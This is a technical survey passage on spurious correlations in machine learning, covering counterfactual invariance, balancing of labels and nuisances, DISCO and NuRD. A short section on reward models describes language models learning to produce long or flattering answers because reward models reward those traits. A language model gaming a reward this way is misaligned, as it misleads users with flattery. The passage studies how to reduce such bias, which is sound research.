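Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, work out how far independence from Z can be from counterfactual invariance to Z, using a binary output that depends on a binary Z. Each case must follow one of four rules: the output is always 0, always 1, equal to Z, or the opposite of Z. If the output is independent of Z, the data show it to be 0 with the same frequency p for both values of Z, but this doesn't determine the share of cases that follow each rule. The share whose output would stay the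 same if Z changed is 1 − 2p + 2λ, where λ, the share following "always 0", can lie anywhere between max(0, 2p − 1) and p.

With p = 0.5, that share can be anything from 0 to 1, so an output can satisfy exact independence and still flip every time. With p = 0.9, the share is at least 0.8, but only because one output value is rare, which limits how often the output can flip. Fawkes and Evans prove that in general no set of independences puts any lower limit on the share. Among discrete models that satisfy the required independences, the invariant ones have measure zero, so a model picked at random would almost certainly not be invariant.

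Fawkes and Evans also prove that in almost all discrete models, a function is counterfactually invariant only if it uses no variables that Z influences. If Z influences everything in the input, only constant functions are invariant. This is a serious problem for counterfactual fairness, since many researchers hold that sex or race influences nearly everything recorded about a person. The implications for photographs are less clear, because the theorem covers discrete models, and Fawkes and Evans only raise the question of whether it extends to others.

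The experiments of Veitch and colleagues are more encouraging than these theorems. An independence penalty reduced the share of predictions that changed when they altered the nuisance. But the theorems show that this reduction isn't guaranteed, so a developer has to test for it with altered inputs and can't rely on a low penalty at the end of training.

### Conditional distance correlation

MMD compares groups, so it suits a nuisance with a few values better than a continuous one such as age or lighting angle. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) replaces MMD with conditional distance correlation. For every pair of images, this measure compares the distance between the model's two predictions with the distance between the two nuisance values, giving more weight to pairs with similar labels. It is zero only if prediction and nuisance are independent given the label, and it works for continuous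 labels and several nuisances at once. Computing it directly takes memory that grows with the cube of the batch size. *DISCO* rearranges the sums so that memory grows with the square, which makes the penalty usable in training.

They assume that the label causes the input. Under that assumption, as in the table of paths above, conditioning on the label deals with the nuisance whether it is linked to the label by a common cause, by selection or as an effect of the label. They prove that a predictor satisfying the constraint has no remaining indirect or spurious effects of the nuisance, provided that it includes every such variable. They define these effects in terms of probabilities, not single images, so their result doesn't conflict with that of Fawkes and Evans.

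On six datasets, the two versions of the method matched or beat most of seven rival methods. One task was to predict sex from photographs of faces, using training data selected so that sex was correlated with skin tone. On an unbiased test set, ordinary training reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, the better version of the method reached 86.0%, and a network trained on unbiased data reached 90.4%. On Waterbirds, a rival method scored highest, with 89.4% against 87.4%.

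In an experiment with simple drawn shapes, where the researchers could change one property and redraw the image, they gave the method information about only one of two nuisances. The model was less sensitive to both than an ordinary network, but did not ignore them as fully as when the method had information about both. The method also needs some counterexamples. If water birds never appeared on land in the data, there would be no way to separate the bird from the water using that data.

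### Reward models

Since 2025, researchers have applied these constraints to reward models, which score a language model's answers to guide its further training. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. If people tend to prefer long or flattering answers, the reward model learns to reward length and flattery, and the language model learns to write longer or more flattering answers.

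Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into bins by length or another nuisance variable and add an MMD penalty between every pair of bins. One version applies the penalty across all answers, and another applies it separately within the preferred answers and within the rejected ones. They report that this reduces several biases, including those toward length and flattery.

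Their causal graph has an arrow from the nuisance straight to the preference label, because length sways the people who choose. Quality also influences the label, so the path is F → Y ← Z and the label is a collider. The version that compares all answers fits this graph, rather than the one that splits them by label. In one of their tests, they created a bias toward flattery by putting the words "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred answer 80% of the time and in front of the rejected one otherwise. There the label affects the nuisance, so the split version fits.

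Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to recover the hidden factors behind a text and train the reward model only on those that are independent of the nuisance. They prove that these factors can be recovered if the nuisance has at least two values and changes the other factors enough. Their method applies the marginal constraint, so it has the same weakness. If selection has made good answers longer in the data, quality is no longer independent of length, and the method would discard quality.

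They also cover the case where nobody has recorded the nuisance. They then infer it by comparing different people's preferences, assuming that everyone cares about the legitimate factors and that no illegitimate factor influences everyone. A bias shared by all annotators would therefore be mistaken for a legitimate preference.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that separates the causal from the non-causal parts of its representation. On answers to math problems, the model's average reward hardly changed with length (the standard deviation across length groups was 0.03), while other models' rewards fell markedly for long answers. The measurement covers only the preferred answers, so it is evidence about independence given the label, not about marginal independence. It also compares only averages, which can be equal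 for short and long answers even if the rewards are spread differently.

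## Why balancing the label and the nuisance does not always break their link

A developer who has recorded the nuisance can also leave the training objective alone and change the data so that cows and camels appear equally often on grass and on sand. The background alone then gives no information about the animal, but a network may still have reason to use it. A classifier predicts from the whole image X, which is a collider in the graph Y → X ← Z, so every prediction conditions on a collider. The animal and the background can therefore be independent across the training set and still dependent among images that look alike.

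### Separable and mixed features

Whether this happens depends on how the label and the nuisance combine in the input. By Bayes' rule, P(Y = y | X = x) is proportional to

P(y) · Σ P(z | y) P(x | y, z),

where the sum runs over the values z of the nuisance. Balancing replaces P(z | y) with P(z). It does not change P(x | y, z), the process by which the animal and the background produce an image.

Suppose the input has two parts, x₁, which depends only on the label, and x₂, which depends only on the nuisance, such as the outline of an animal and the colour of the ground. Then P(x | y, z) is P(x₁ | y) times P(x₂ | z). In balanced data, the sum over z becomes P(x₁ | y) times a factor that doesn't involve the label and so cancels. The best predictor uses x₁ alone, and it keeps working if the association between label and nuisance changes. The input is still a collider, but this is an exception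 in which the label and the nuisance stay independent given the input, because its probability factorises.

In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show that this argument fails if some part of the input mixes the label y and the nuisance z. The simplest mixed input is a single number, x = y + z + noise. It could be the brightness of an animal's coat in a photograph, which depends on both the coat and the light.

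Let y, z and the noise be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of x is then 3 and its covariance with y is 1, so the best prediction of y from x is x/3. Its average squared error is 2/3, compared with 1 for always predicting 0. By the earlier formula for normal causes, y and z have a correlation of −1/2 given x. If x = 3, the best prediction is y = 1. If we also learn that z = 3, the light accounts for all the brightness and the best prediction falls to 0. If z = −1, it rises to 2.

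The weight of 1/3 is right only if the coat and the light are unrelated. If their correlation in new data is ρ, the balanced predictor's error is 2/3 − 4ρ/9. The table compares this predictor with one trained on data in which the correlation was 0.9.

| Correlation of y and z in new data | Error after training at correlation 0.9 | Error after balanced training | Error of always answering 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
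| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1 |
| −0.9 | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1 |

Balancing makes little difference here. When the association reverses, both predictors do worse than one that ignores the input, because pale coats then tend to appear in dim light and the effects of coat and light nearly cancel.

A mixed feature's relation to the label can also change sign. If z equals −2y plus noise, then y + z + noise is −y plus noise, and a predictor that learned to answer "pale" for bright coats gets the direction backwards. Puli and colleagues study a family of distributions in which z equals a·y plus noise and the input has two coordinates, one built from y − z and one from y + z. A model trained at a = 1 does worse at a = −1 than a model with no input, and balanced training doesn't rule out the same failure.

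Adding their two coordinates would cancel z and leave only the label and noise. But the best predictor on balanced data gives less weight to the noisier coordinate, so part of z remains. Puli and colleagues point out that if a predictor relies on mixed features, knowing the exact value of the nuisance would improve its predictions. They use this observation to build a training method, nuisance-randomized distillation, which the next section describes.

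Medical data often contain mixed features. *Meta Learning not to Learn* (2025) gives the example of a patient's age, a common nuisance in predicting the course of an illness that is often biologically relevant too. Reweighting is enough if the nuisance and the outcome have no causal relationship. But if the input mixes them, a model trained on reweighted data can still infer the nuisance and use it, so it can do badly when the nuisance shifts.

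### Joint balancing on four causal graphs

The most thorough study of these failures is by Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. They define the jointly balanced version of a distribution P as

Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z) · P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z).

Balancing gives each case a weight equal to the frequency its combination of label and nuisance would have if the two were independent, divided by the combination's actual frequency. In the earlier example of 500 photographs, 200 show cows on grass, 50 show cows on sand, 200 show camels on sand and 50 show camels on grass. The common combinations get a weight of 0.625 and the rare ones 2.5, so each combination counts as 125 photographs. Developers can get the same effect by dropping, copying or resampling cases, or by weighting the loss.

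Balancing the labels alone doesn't break the link. The 500 photographs already contain as many cows as camels, and the link remains. Balancing the labels can even make the nuisance less balanced. Suppose a quarter of cases have Y = 1, all of them with Z = 1, and a third of the remaining cases also have Z = 1. Half of all cases then have Z = 1, but this rises to two-thirds once the two labels are equally common.

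Schrouff and colleagues ask whether a model trained on Q is risk-invariant, meaning that its average loss is the same under every association between label and nuisance, and whether it is optimal, meaning that no other model has a lower loss. They consider four graphs, all with a hidden common cause of Y and Z:

- The label causes the core features, and the nuisance affects a separate part of the input. Balancing gives a model that is both risk-invariant and optimal.
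- The core features cause the label, and the nuisance again affects a separate part. The model is risk-invariant but not optimal.
- The label causes the core features, but a second nuisance, which nobody balanced, also affects the input. The model is neither.
- The label and the nuisance both cause the same part of the input. The model is neither.

They tested each graph on partly artificial data. In the digit tasks, a network decides whether a handwritten digit is below 5, and red or blue noise covers the top of the image. In the unbalanced data, the noise is red for 95% of the small digits and 10% of the large ones. In the review task, BERT predicts whether readers found an Amazon review helpful, and the nuisance is a meaningless suffix like the one Veitch and colleagues used. The last two columns of the table show results on test data with no association between the label and the nuisance,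 and the worst group is the one on which the model does worst.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy without the association | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, coloured noise | unbalanced | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| Digits, coloured noise | jointly balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| Reviews | labels balanced | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 |
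| Reviews | jointly balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 |
| Digits, second nuisance | jointly balanced | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.555 |
| Digits, mixed colour | jointly balanced | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.000 |

Balancing works in the first digit task, where colour and digit occupy separate parts of the image. A simple classifier could recover the colour from the network's representation 99.6% of the time after unbalanced training, but only 48.6% of the time after balanced training, which is about as often as by guessing.

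In the third task, a green cross appears on one side of the image for 20% of the small digits and 90% of the large ones. Balancing label and colour weakens the link between colour and cross, but the cross still predicts the label. The network learns to use the cross and loses accuracy when it becomes uninformative.

In the mixed task, the training and test images are generated differently. In training, a variable Z is independent of the label, and the noise is blue if the digit is large or Z = 1, so red noise appears only with small digits. In the test set, Z alone sets the colour, so half of the large digits have red noise, a combination absent from the training data. These digits are probably the group with an accuracy of 0.000. A network that gets all of them wrong, along with some of the small digits on blue, would score about two-thirds overall, which matches the result.

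This test changes how the label and the nuisance produce the image, whereas Schrouff and colleagues' definition of risk-invariance keeps that process fixed and changes only their association. With the process fixed, red would still occur only with small digits, so a model using only colour would be right 75% of the time on balanced data and at least 50% of the time under any association. The score of 0.000 is therefore evidence that the network relies on the mixed feature, but it overstates the harm that changing the association alone would cause.

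An example in their appendix shows the problem without changing the process. Let Y and Z be independent fair coins, and let X = 1 if either equals 1. Given X, the best prediction is that Y = 1 with probability 2/3 when X = 1 and 0 when X = 0. This prediction averages 2/3 among cases with Z = 1 and 1/3 among cases with Z = 0, although Y = 1 in half of each group. If Z were a person's sex, a model that learned this prediction from balanced data would give one sex twice the average score of the other.

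In the review task, joint balancing reduced accuracy on data like the training set from 0.658 to 0.574. Some of this drop is harmless, because the higher accuracy came partly from using the suffix, which an invariant model can't use. The rest happens because balancing changes the core features.

### Balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow

In the first digit task, balanced data can be treated as data from a graph without the hidden common cause and its arrows. Schrouff and colleagues prove that this does not hold in general, because balanced data need not satisfy the independences of the graph with the unwanted path removed.

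The main counterexample is the graph F → Y ← U → Z, where the label Y is a collider. The core features F and the nuisance Z are independent in the original data. Balancing gives each case a weight that depends on both Y and Z, which links F to Z.

In the earlier example, half of all reviews are detailed and, independently, half are upbeat reviews of books. We now suppose that a review gets a "helpful" vote 90% of the time if it is detailed and about a book, 50% of the time if only one of these is true, and 10% of the time if neither is. Before balancing, half of the upbeat reviews are detailed, and so are half of the others. After we balance the data so that the vote and the tone are independent, 40% of the upbeat reviews are detailed, compared with 60% of the others. If we deleted the hidden cause from the graph, detail and tone would be independent.

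Penalties chosen from the original graph can therefore fail on balanced data. For this graph, the marginal penalty is the right one, and on the original data it lets the model use everything in F. On balanced data, F depends on the nuisance, so the same penalty removes useful information. Schrouff and colleagues found this with the reviews. On the original data, medium to strong penalties made accuracy nearly constant across different associations between the label and the nuisance. On balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy vary more, and it was lower overall.

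Balancing can also create the dependence it is meant to remove. Suppose the nuisance influences the input and the input alone determines the label (Z → X → Y). The label is then independent of the nuisance given the input. Let Z be a fair coin, X agree with Z in 80% of cases, and Y agree with X in 80% of cases. If X = 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.8 for either value of Z. After joint balancing, this probability is 0.65 if Z = 1 and 0.89 if Z = 0.

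When the label causes the core features, the conditional penalty remains valid after balancing. On the digits with mixed colour, a moderate conditional penalty markedly improved performance on the worst group. On the digits with the green cross, it reduced performance on the worst group to chance. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that the network then relied on the cross alone.

They propose using these patterns to diagnose real data, and try this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the label is blond hair. About half of the women and 7% of the men are blond. On a balanced test set, training on balanced data raised accuracy in the worst group from 0.314 to 0.674, still far below the overall accuracy of 0.839. Pre-training the network on a large image collection raised worst-group accuracy to 0.726 without clearly making error rates more equal between men and women. Using the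 conditional penalty on the original data lowered worst-group accuracy to 0.146. The penalty should help with mixed features and harm when there is another confounder, so they conclude that there is probably another confounder. They reached this conclusion by elimination, and found no other recorded attribute that clearly accounted for the gap.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Even if the label and the nuisance are separate in the input, the network may mix them. A common method is to train a network on ordinary data and then retrain only its last layer on a small balanced set. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) tested this method on images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph. The photograph determines the label, and the digit is correlated with the label in the ordinary data.

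Chew and Wang replaced one half of the image at a time and measured how much the output changed. In a network trained without the correlation, the half containing the photograph accounted for 95.6% of the change. In the ordinary network it accounted for 69.9%, and this rose only to 81.6% after they retrained the last layer on balanced data. They trace the problem to a step that averages each feature over all positions in the image, which combines the two halves before the last layer. When they replaced the averaging with a layer that learns which positions to use, and trained that layer on the same balanced set, the photograph's share rose to 95.2%. The result may not carry over fully to natural photographs, where the animal and its surroundings don't occupy fixed halves.

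How developers balance the data also matters. Dropping cases, copying cases and weighting the loss all aim at the same balanced distribution, but *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that the choice among them greatly affected worst-group accuracy for bird and celebrity photographs, while average accuracy hardly differed. Dropping cases also leaves less data for training. *When More is Less* (2023), a study of data pooled from several hospitals, found that balancing the frequency of a disease between hospitals often helped but sometimes didn't. It helped more consistently in comparisons that kept the amount of data the same.

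Other recent work finds that balance may be unnecessary. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on datasets of equal size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. For chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether the training set contained only older patients or none. For skin images, a model that had seen no images from one source was almost 10% less accurate on that source. The effect was larger when the pre-trained model's representations separated the groups more clearly. These experiments varied each group's share, not the association between group and label, so they provide only indirect evidence about spurious correlations.

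Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, vary the association too. They calculated the average accuracy over the four combinations of label and nuisance for 117,649 training mixtures. Full balance gave 0.921, and a tenth of the mixtures, including very uneven ones, reached at least about 0.918. Their model has one normally distributed feature for the label and another for the nuisance, so it covers only the separable case, in which full balance should work, and not the mixed case, in which balance may not be enough.

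### When the opened path is worth using

The dependence between label and nuisance given the input is real. A bright patch in a photograph is weaker evidence of a pale coat when the light is bright, so a model that accounts for the light will predict the coat's color more accurately. In the example x = y + z + noise, a predictor that sees the light z as well as x should predict (x − z)/2. Its average squared error is 1/2, compared with 2/3 for a predictor that sees only x. Its error also stays at 1/2 under every correlation between coat and light, because subtracting z removes the light's effect completely.

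Giving a predictor the nuisance as an input can therefore make it more robust. A predictor fails when it receives only the mixture and has to estimate how much of it to attribute to the nuisance. Balanced training still matters, because a model trained on data where pale coats and bright light went together would also use the light as direct evidence of a pale coat.

Using the nuisance this way can make explanations of a model misleading. Feature attribution methods score how much each input contributed to a prediction. In (x − z)/2, brighter light lowers the prediction, although light and coat are unrelated in the balanced data. *cc-Shapley* (2026) finds that collider bias of this kind can reverse the sign of a feature's relevance. Its correction requires knowing the causal graph.

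Cho makes a similar case for using context. If leaves hide most of a bird, a horizontal branch near the bottom of the picture is still useful evidence of the bird, provided the picture comes from a forest. A predictor restricted to stable features ignores this evidence, so it is probably less accurate in any known environment. Cho suggests keeping a stable predictor and adding a second set of features for each new environment, which could be learned from a few labelled examples. *Contextual Reliability* (2023) objects to a fixed division of features into spurious and non-spurious. For a self-driving car, the speed of a car in the next lane is usually irrelevant, but if that car brakes, a pedestrian may be crossing.

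Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, work out when such evidence helps. An outcome Y is the sum of an observed cause A, a hidden cause B and noise. A third variable, P, equals B − A plus noise and does not influence Y. A, B and the two noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. Predicting Y from A alone gives an average squared error of 2. Using P as well, with the prediction (3A + P)/2, lowers the error to 1.5.

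P is a collider between A and B. Among cases with the same P, a higher A goes with a higher B, which is why the weight on A rises from 1 to 1.5. The larger weight overstates A's causal effect, but it is right for prediction as long as P arises in the same way. Adding further noise to P with a variance above 2 makes this predictor worse than A alone. But a shift in the average of the hidden cause makes P more useful, because P carries some information about the shift.

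Zuo and Wang therefore train a rule that decides, for each new environment, whether to use variables like P. It relies on properties of the unlabelled inputs, such as their variances, because extra noise in P changes them. The rule beat fixed choices of variables in simulations and in two applications, though the gains in one of them, predicting income from census data, were small. It needs training environments in which some of the shifts broke the link between P and the hidden cause. It also can't work if a harmful shift and a harmless one change the inputs in the same way.

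## Training a representation that keeps the label and the nuisance independent

Balancing can fail when part of the input mixes the label with the nuisance, because conditioning on the input makes the two dependent again. But a network makes its final prediction from a representation R = r(X), and conditioning on some representations leaves the label and nuisance independent. In 2021, Puli and colleagues introduced nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD), which balances the data and then adds a penalty that pushes the network towards such a representation.

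### Distributions that differ only in the association

NuRD assumes that training data and future data both come from distributions of the form

p(y) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | y, z),

where only the middle factor changes from one distribution D to another. In the animal photographs, this means that cows are equally common everywhere and that a cow on sand looks the same in every country. Only the share of cows that stand on sand varies. Every background must also be possible for every animal. If the frequency of the labels changes too, but the developer knows the new frequency, weighting the training cases accordingly restores the assumption.

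The assumption that p(x | y, z) stays fixed fits tasks in which the label causes the input. If the core features cause the label and a hidden cause links the label and the nuisance, p(x | y, z) changes when the label-nuisance association changes, and the guarantees below no longer follow.

Puli and colleagues score a predictor by the average log probability it gives to the correct label. The baseline ignores the input and predicts the label frequencies p(y).

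### Uncorrelating representations

A representation r(X) is uncorrelating if, under the balanced distribution, the label Y is independent of the nuisance Z given r(X). This means that once r(X) is known, also knowing Z cannot improve a prediction of Y under that distribution.

Puli and colleagues' main example is the family described earlier, in which both input coordinates mix label and nuisance. The label y is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the nuisance is z = a·y + noise, where a sets the association, and the coordinates are:

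- x₁ = y − z + noise with variance 1.5;
- x₂ = y + z + noise with variance 0.5.

The noise in z also has variance 0.5. The sum of the two coordinates is 2y plus noise, so it is uncorrelating. Predicting y from the sum gives an average squared error of 1/3 for every value of a.

The table compares this predictor with the best predictor for data with a = 1 and the best predictor for balanced data (a = 0). Each entry is the gain in average log-probability over the baseline, so a negative entry means the predictor does worse than one that ignores the input.

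| a in new data | Trained at a = 1 | Trained on balanced data | Using only x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| −1 | −0.81 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| −3 | −4.59 | −0.37 | 0.55 |

The balanced predictor is 0.26x₁ + 0.43x₂. It still contains part of z, which makes it worse than the baseline at a = −3. The sum is more stable, but on balanced data it gains only 0.55, compared with 0.59 for the balanced predictor, whose unequal weights make better use of the less noisy coordinate.

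### Why an uncorrelating representation never does worse than the baseline

Let r be an uncorrelating representation. Under the balanced distribution, the probability of the label given r is the same as its probability given r and z, so Bayes' rule gives

p(y | r) = p(y) · p(r | y, z) / p(r | z),

where p(r | z) is the average of p(r | y, z) over the label frequencies. Both p(y) and p(r | y, z) are the same in every distribution of the family. The factor that changes, p_D(z | y), doesn't appear.

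For a single case, the gain over the baseline is the logarithm of p(y | r) / p(y), which equals the logarithm of p(r | y, z) / p(r | z). Since r follows p(r | y, z) in every distribution in the family, the average gain for fixed y and z is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(r | y, z) and p(r | z), a measure of how far apart two distributions are that is never negative. The overall gain on a new distribution averages these divergences, weighted by how often each pair of y and z occurs, so it can't be negative either.

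This guarantee is weak on its own, because a representation that is the same for every input is also uncorrelating and only matches the baseline. The guarantee is also about average log-probability, not accuracy.

### What the optimality theorem adds

Puli and colleagues' Theorem 1 identifies the best uncorrelating representation. They call a representation maximally blocking if, once we know it and the nuisance, no other uncorrelating representation gives any further information about the label. The theorem has three parts:

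- A maximally blocking representation does at least as well as every other uncorrelating one on every distribution in the family.
- It also has the most information about the label under the balanced distribution.
- Any uncorrelating representation with equally much information performs equally well on every distribution.

A developer can therefore look for the uncorrelating representation that best predicts the label on balanced training data, without any data from the places where the model will be used. When the task is to tell cows from penguins, a cut-out of the animal is maximally blocking. The number of legs does just as well, because the rest of the body gives no further information about which animal it is.

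The theorem assumes that a maximally blocking representation exists, and it compares only uncorrelating representations. Other predictors can be better on some distributions. In the table, the balanced predictor is better at a = 1 and a = 0.

If the nuisance is available at prediction time, the input and the nuisance together are always uncorrelating and maximally blocking. The prediction (x − z)/2 in the earlier example of coat and light uses both.

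### Balancing when the nuisance is an image

The first step of NuRD estimates the balanced distribution. One version weights each case by p(y) / p(y | z), as in joint balancing.

With two backgrounds, a developer can compute these weights by counting images. But NuRD also handles nuisances such as the border of a photograph, which is different in every image, so methods that group the data by nuisance and label would have one image per group. NuRD instead trains a network to predict the label from the nuisance alone and computes the weights from its output.

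If this network memorized the training set, it would give every correct label a probability of 1. If the labels were also equally common, all the weights would be equal and the balancing would have no effect. Puli and colleagues therefore split the data into five parts and weight each part using a network trained on the other four (cross-fitting).

The other version trains a generative model of p(x | y, z), then draws labels and nuisances independently and generates an input for each pair.

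### The penalty and the critic

The second step, distillation, trains the representation and the final predictor together on the balanced data to maximize

average log p(y | r(x)) − λ · I([Y, R]; Z).

The first term rewards correct predictions. The second penalizes the mutual information between the nuisance and the pair of label and representation, which is zero only if the nuisance is independent of the pair. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty.

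Nobody can compute this mutual information directly for a neural network, so NuRD estimates it with a second network, the critic. The critic learns to distinguish genuine triples of label, representation and nuisance from triples whose nuisance comes from a different, randomly chosen example.

If the nuisance is independent of the label-representation pair, the critic can do no better than chance at telling genuine triples from those with a swapped nuisance. The critic's odds that a triple is genuine estimate how many times more likely the triple is in the real data than it would be under independence. The average logarithm of these odds over genuine triples estimates the mutual information between the nuisance and the pair. Training alternates between improving the critic and using its estimate to update the representation.

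### Why the penalty covers the pair

The definition of an uncorrelating representation suggests a different penalty, I(Y; Z | R), the mutual information between label and nuisance given the representation. Puli and colleagues found that training with it can get stuck. In their example, the representation x₂ − x₁ equals 2z plus noise. It contains no information about the label, but it is uncorrelating because also knowing the nuisance doesn't help predict the label. *Meta Learning not to Learn* makes the same point about a predictor that outputs the nuisance.

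With λ = 20, we can score several representations by their information about the label minus 20 times the penalty:

| Representation | Score with the penalty on I(Y; Z \| R) | Score with the penalty on I([Y, R]; Z) |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ − x₁ | 0 | −6.9 |
| x₂ | −3.7 | −6.6 |
| x₁ | −0.85 | −2.7 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A network that starts near x₂ − x₁ has to pass through mixtures such as x₁ or x₂ to reach x₁ + x₂. Under the conditional penalty, these mixtures score lower than the useless starting point, so the network can't leave it through small improvements. The joint penalty greatly lowers the score of the starting point, and the score rises along the path through x₁ to x₁ + x₂.

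The joint penalty equals I(Y; Z | R) plus I(R; Z), so it also requires the representation to be independent of the nuisance. On balanced data, where Y and Z are already independent, this amounts to requiring that R be independent of Z given Y, the conditional constraint discussed earlier for tasks in which the label causes the input. NuRD therefore combines balancing with that constraint, and the critic lets it handle nuisances with too many values to compare group by group.

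### What the joint penalty gives up

Some useful representations depend on the nuisance. Suppose a camera identifies an animal correctly 90% of the time by day and 50% of the time at night, and each image also shows whether it is day or night, which is the nuisance. The best predictor uses the camera's answer by day and gives the two labels equal probability at night. Its accuracy is 70% if half of the images are taken at night. The image is uncorrelating because it shows the time of day, so the guarantee above applies.

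The joint penalty rules this predictor out. At night the image carries no information about the animal. The penalty requires the representation to have the same distribution by day as at night for each animal, so it can't carry information about the animal by day either, and accuracy falls to 50%. Puli and colleagues use an example with these probabilities to prove that the joint penalty can exclude the best uncorrelating representation. They also show that every counterfactually invariant representation satisfies the joint constraint, so requiring counterfactual invariance can exclude the best one too.

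Kavak and colleagues reply that this objection applies to representations meant to keep as much information about the input as possible, whereas their method constrains only the final prediction. In the camera example, however, the prediction itself gets worse. They argue more convincingly that a predictor that uses the nuisance changes its answers when the nuisance changes, and they accept lower accuracy to avoid this. Whether to accept lower accuracy depends on the purpose. A wildlife survey can let its model be less confident at night, but a bank may not want a model that is less confident about applicants of one sex.

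### Four experiments

Puli and colleagues tested NuRD on four tasks with two equally common classes, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. In each task, the test data reverse the association between label and nuisance found in the training data.

- **Gaussians.** The label is a coin toss, and the input again has one coordinate built from y − z and one from y + z. The first is very noisy and the second almost noiseless.
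- **Coloured digits.** The images show zeros and ones, and the digit matches the label only 75% of the time. In training, 90% of red images have one label and 90% of green images the other.
- **Waterbirds.** In training, 90% of water birds are on water and 90% of land birds on land. NuRD receives the pixels outside the central 196 × 196 square of each 224 × 224 image as the nuisance.
- **Chest X-rays.** The task is to detect pneumonia. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images come from one collection and 90% of the healthy ones from another. The nuisance is a four-pixel border around each 32 × 32 image, which lies outside the lungs.

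The table gives percent accuracy on held-out data like the training set, then on the reversed test data. The last column gives a reference accuracy on the test data for a model that doesn't exploit the association.

| Task | Ordinary training | NuRD with weights | NuRD with generated data | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians | 84, then 39 | 71, then 58 | 71, then 58 | 62 |
| Coloured digits | 90, then 10 | 75, then 75 | 73, then 68 | 75 |
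| Waterbirds | 91, then 66 | 85, then 83 | none | 90 |
| Chest X-rays | 89, then 37 | 75, then 61 | 70, then 41 | unknown |

Ordinary training does worse than guessing on three of the four tasks. Its 10% on the digits is what a classifier using only colour would get. NuRD with weights beats guessing on every task and comes close to the reference on the Gaussians and digits. The generative version depends on the quality of its images. On Waterbirds, classifiers trained on generated images did no better than chance on real ones, so Puli and colleagues report no figure for the generative version on that task.

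On data like the training set, NuRD with weights is 6 to 15 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training, because ordinary training uses the association between the label and the nuisance. A developer who is sure that the association will persist has no reason to stop using it. The training procedure itself lowers accuracy only slightly. When neither the training nor the test data contained an association, NuRD with a constant in place of the nuisance reached 88% on Waterbirds, compared with 89% for ordinary training.

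The nuisance needs to be known only during training. The image border is an easy nuisance to obtain, and it helps because it is informative about the nuisance in the rest of the image. Cropping out the border doesn't solve the problem, because the centre also shows the background or traces of the scanner. Ordinary training on the cropped images gave 65% on Waterbirds and 39% on the X-rays.

The results also depend on the strength of the penalty, λ. The main results use λ = 1. With λ = 5, some training runs on Waterbirds and the Gaussians ended with accuracy close to 50%. Excluding the runs with a large validation loss, accuracy on Waterbirds averaged 76%.

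These results are from 2021 and come from small networks and small images. Puli and colleagues say that 61% on pneumonia is too low for clinical use.

### How much the penalty contributes

The four experiments compare NuRD with ordinary training, but not with balancing alone. For the Gaussians, we can calculate that the best predictor on the balanced data would be right about 46% of the time on the reversed test data, slightly worse than guessing. NuRD reaches 58%, so the penalty helps when the features are mixed.

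On Waterbirds the penalty may make no difference. *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) recreated the Waterbirds experiment but replaced distillation with ordinary training on weighted data. When the weights were computed from images with the central 196 × 196 square blanked out, leaving only the border, test accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 83% for the original method with its penalty. Bird and background occupy separate pixels in this dataset, so this is the separable case, in which balancing should be enough.

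### When nobody has recorded the nuisance

Most datasets don't record the nuisance, and *Nuisances via Negativa* proves that inputs and labels alone are not enough to guarantee a robust predictor. For any learning algorithm, there is a family of distributions where the balanced predictor is 90% accurate on every member, but the algorithm, trained on one member, does no better than chance on another. The proof constructs two families that share a training distribution but need opposite predictors, so an algorithm that succeeds on one must fail on the other.

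*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with a training set that contains only water birds on water and land birds on land. If the task were to classify backgrounds instead of birds, the images and numerical labels would be exactly the same, but the background would be the right feature to use. Telling the two tasks apart therefore requires knowledge from outside the data.

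In *Nuisances via Negativa*, that knowledge is about the core features. The researchers destroy these features, for instance by cutting a photograph into small patches and shuffling them, which removes the bird's shape but keeps the colours and textures of the background. They then train a network to predict the label from the damaged images. If it does better than chance, it must be using the nuisance, so its predictions can replace p(y | z) in the weights.

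On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 68.0% on the reversed test data, weighting by the recorded background reached 87.2%, and weighting by the shuffled images reached 86.9%. For detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, ordinary training reached 65.3%, weighting by the recorded hospital reached 81.7%, and weighting by images with the heart region blanked out reached 78.7%. The researchers chose this task over pneumonia because even methods given the nuisance did poorly on pneumonia. The approach fails if the damaged images still show some of the core features, and developers can't test for this directly without a record of the nuisance.

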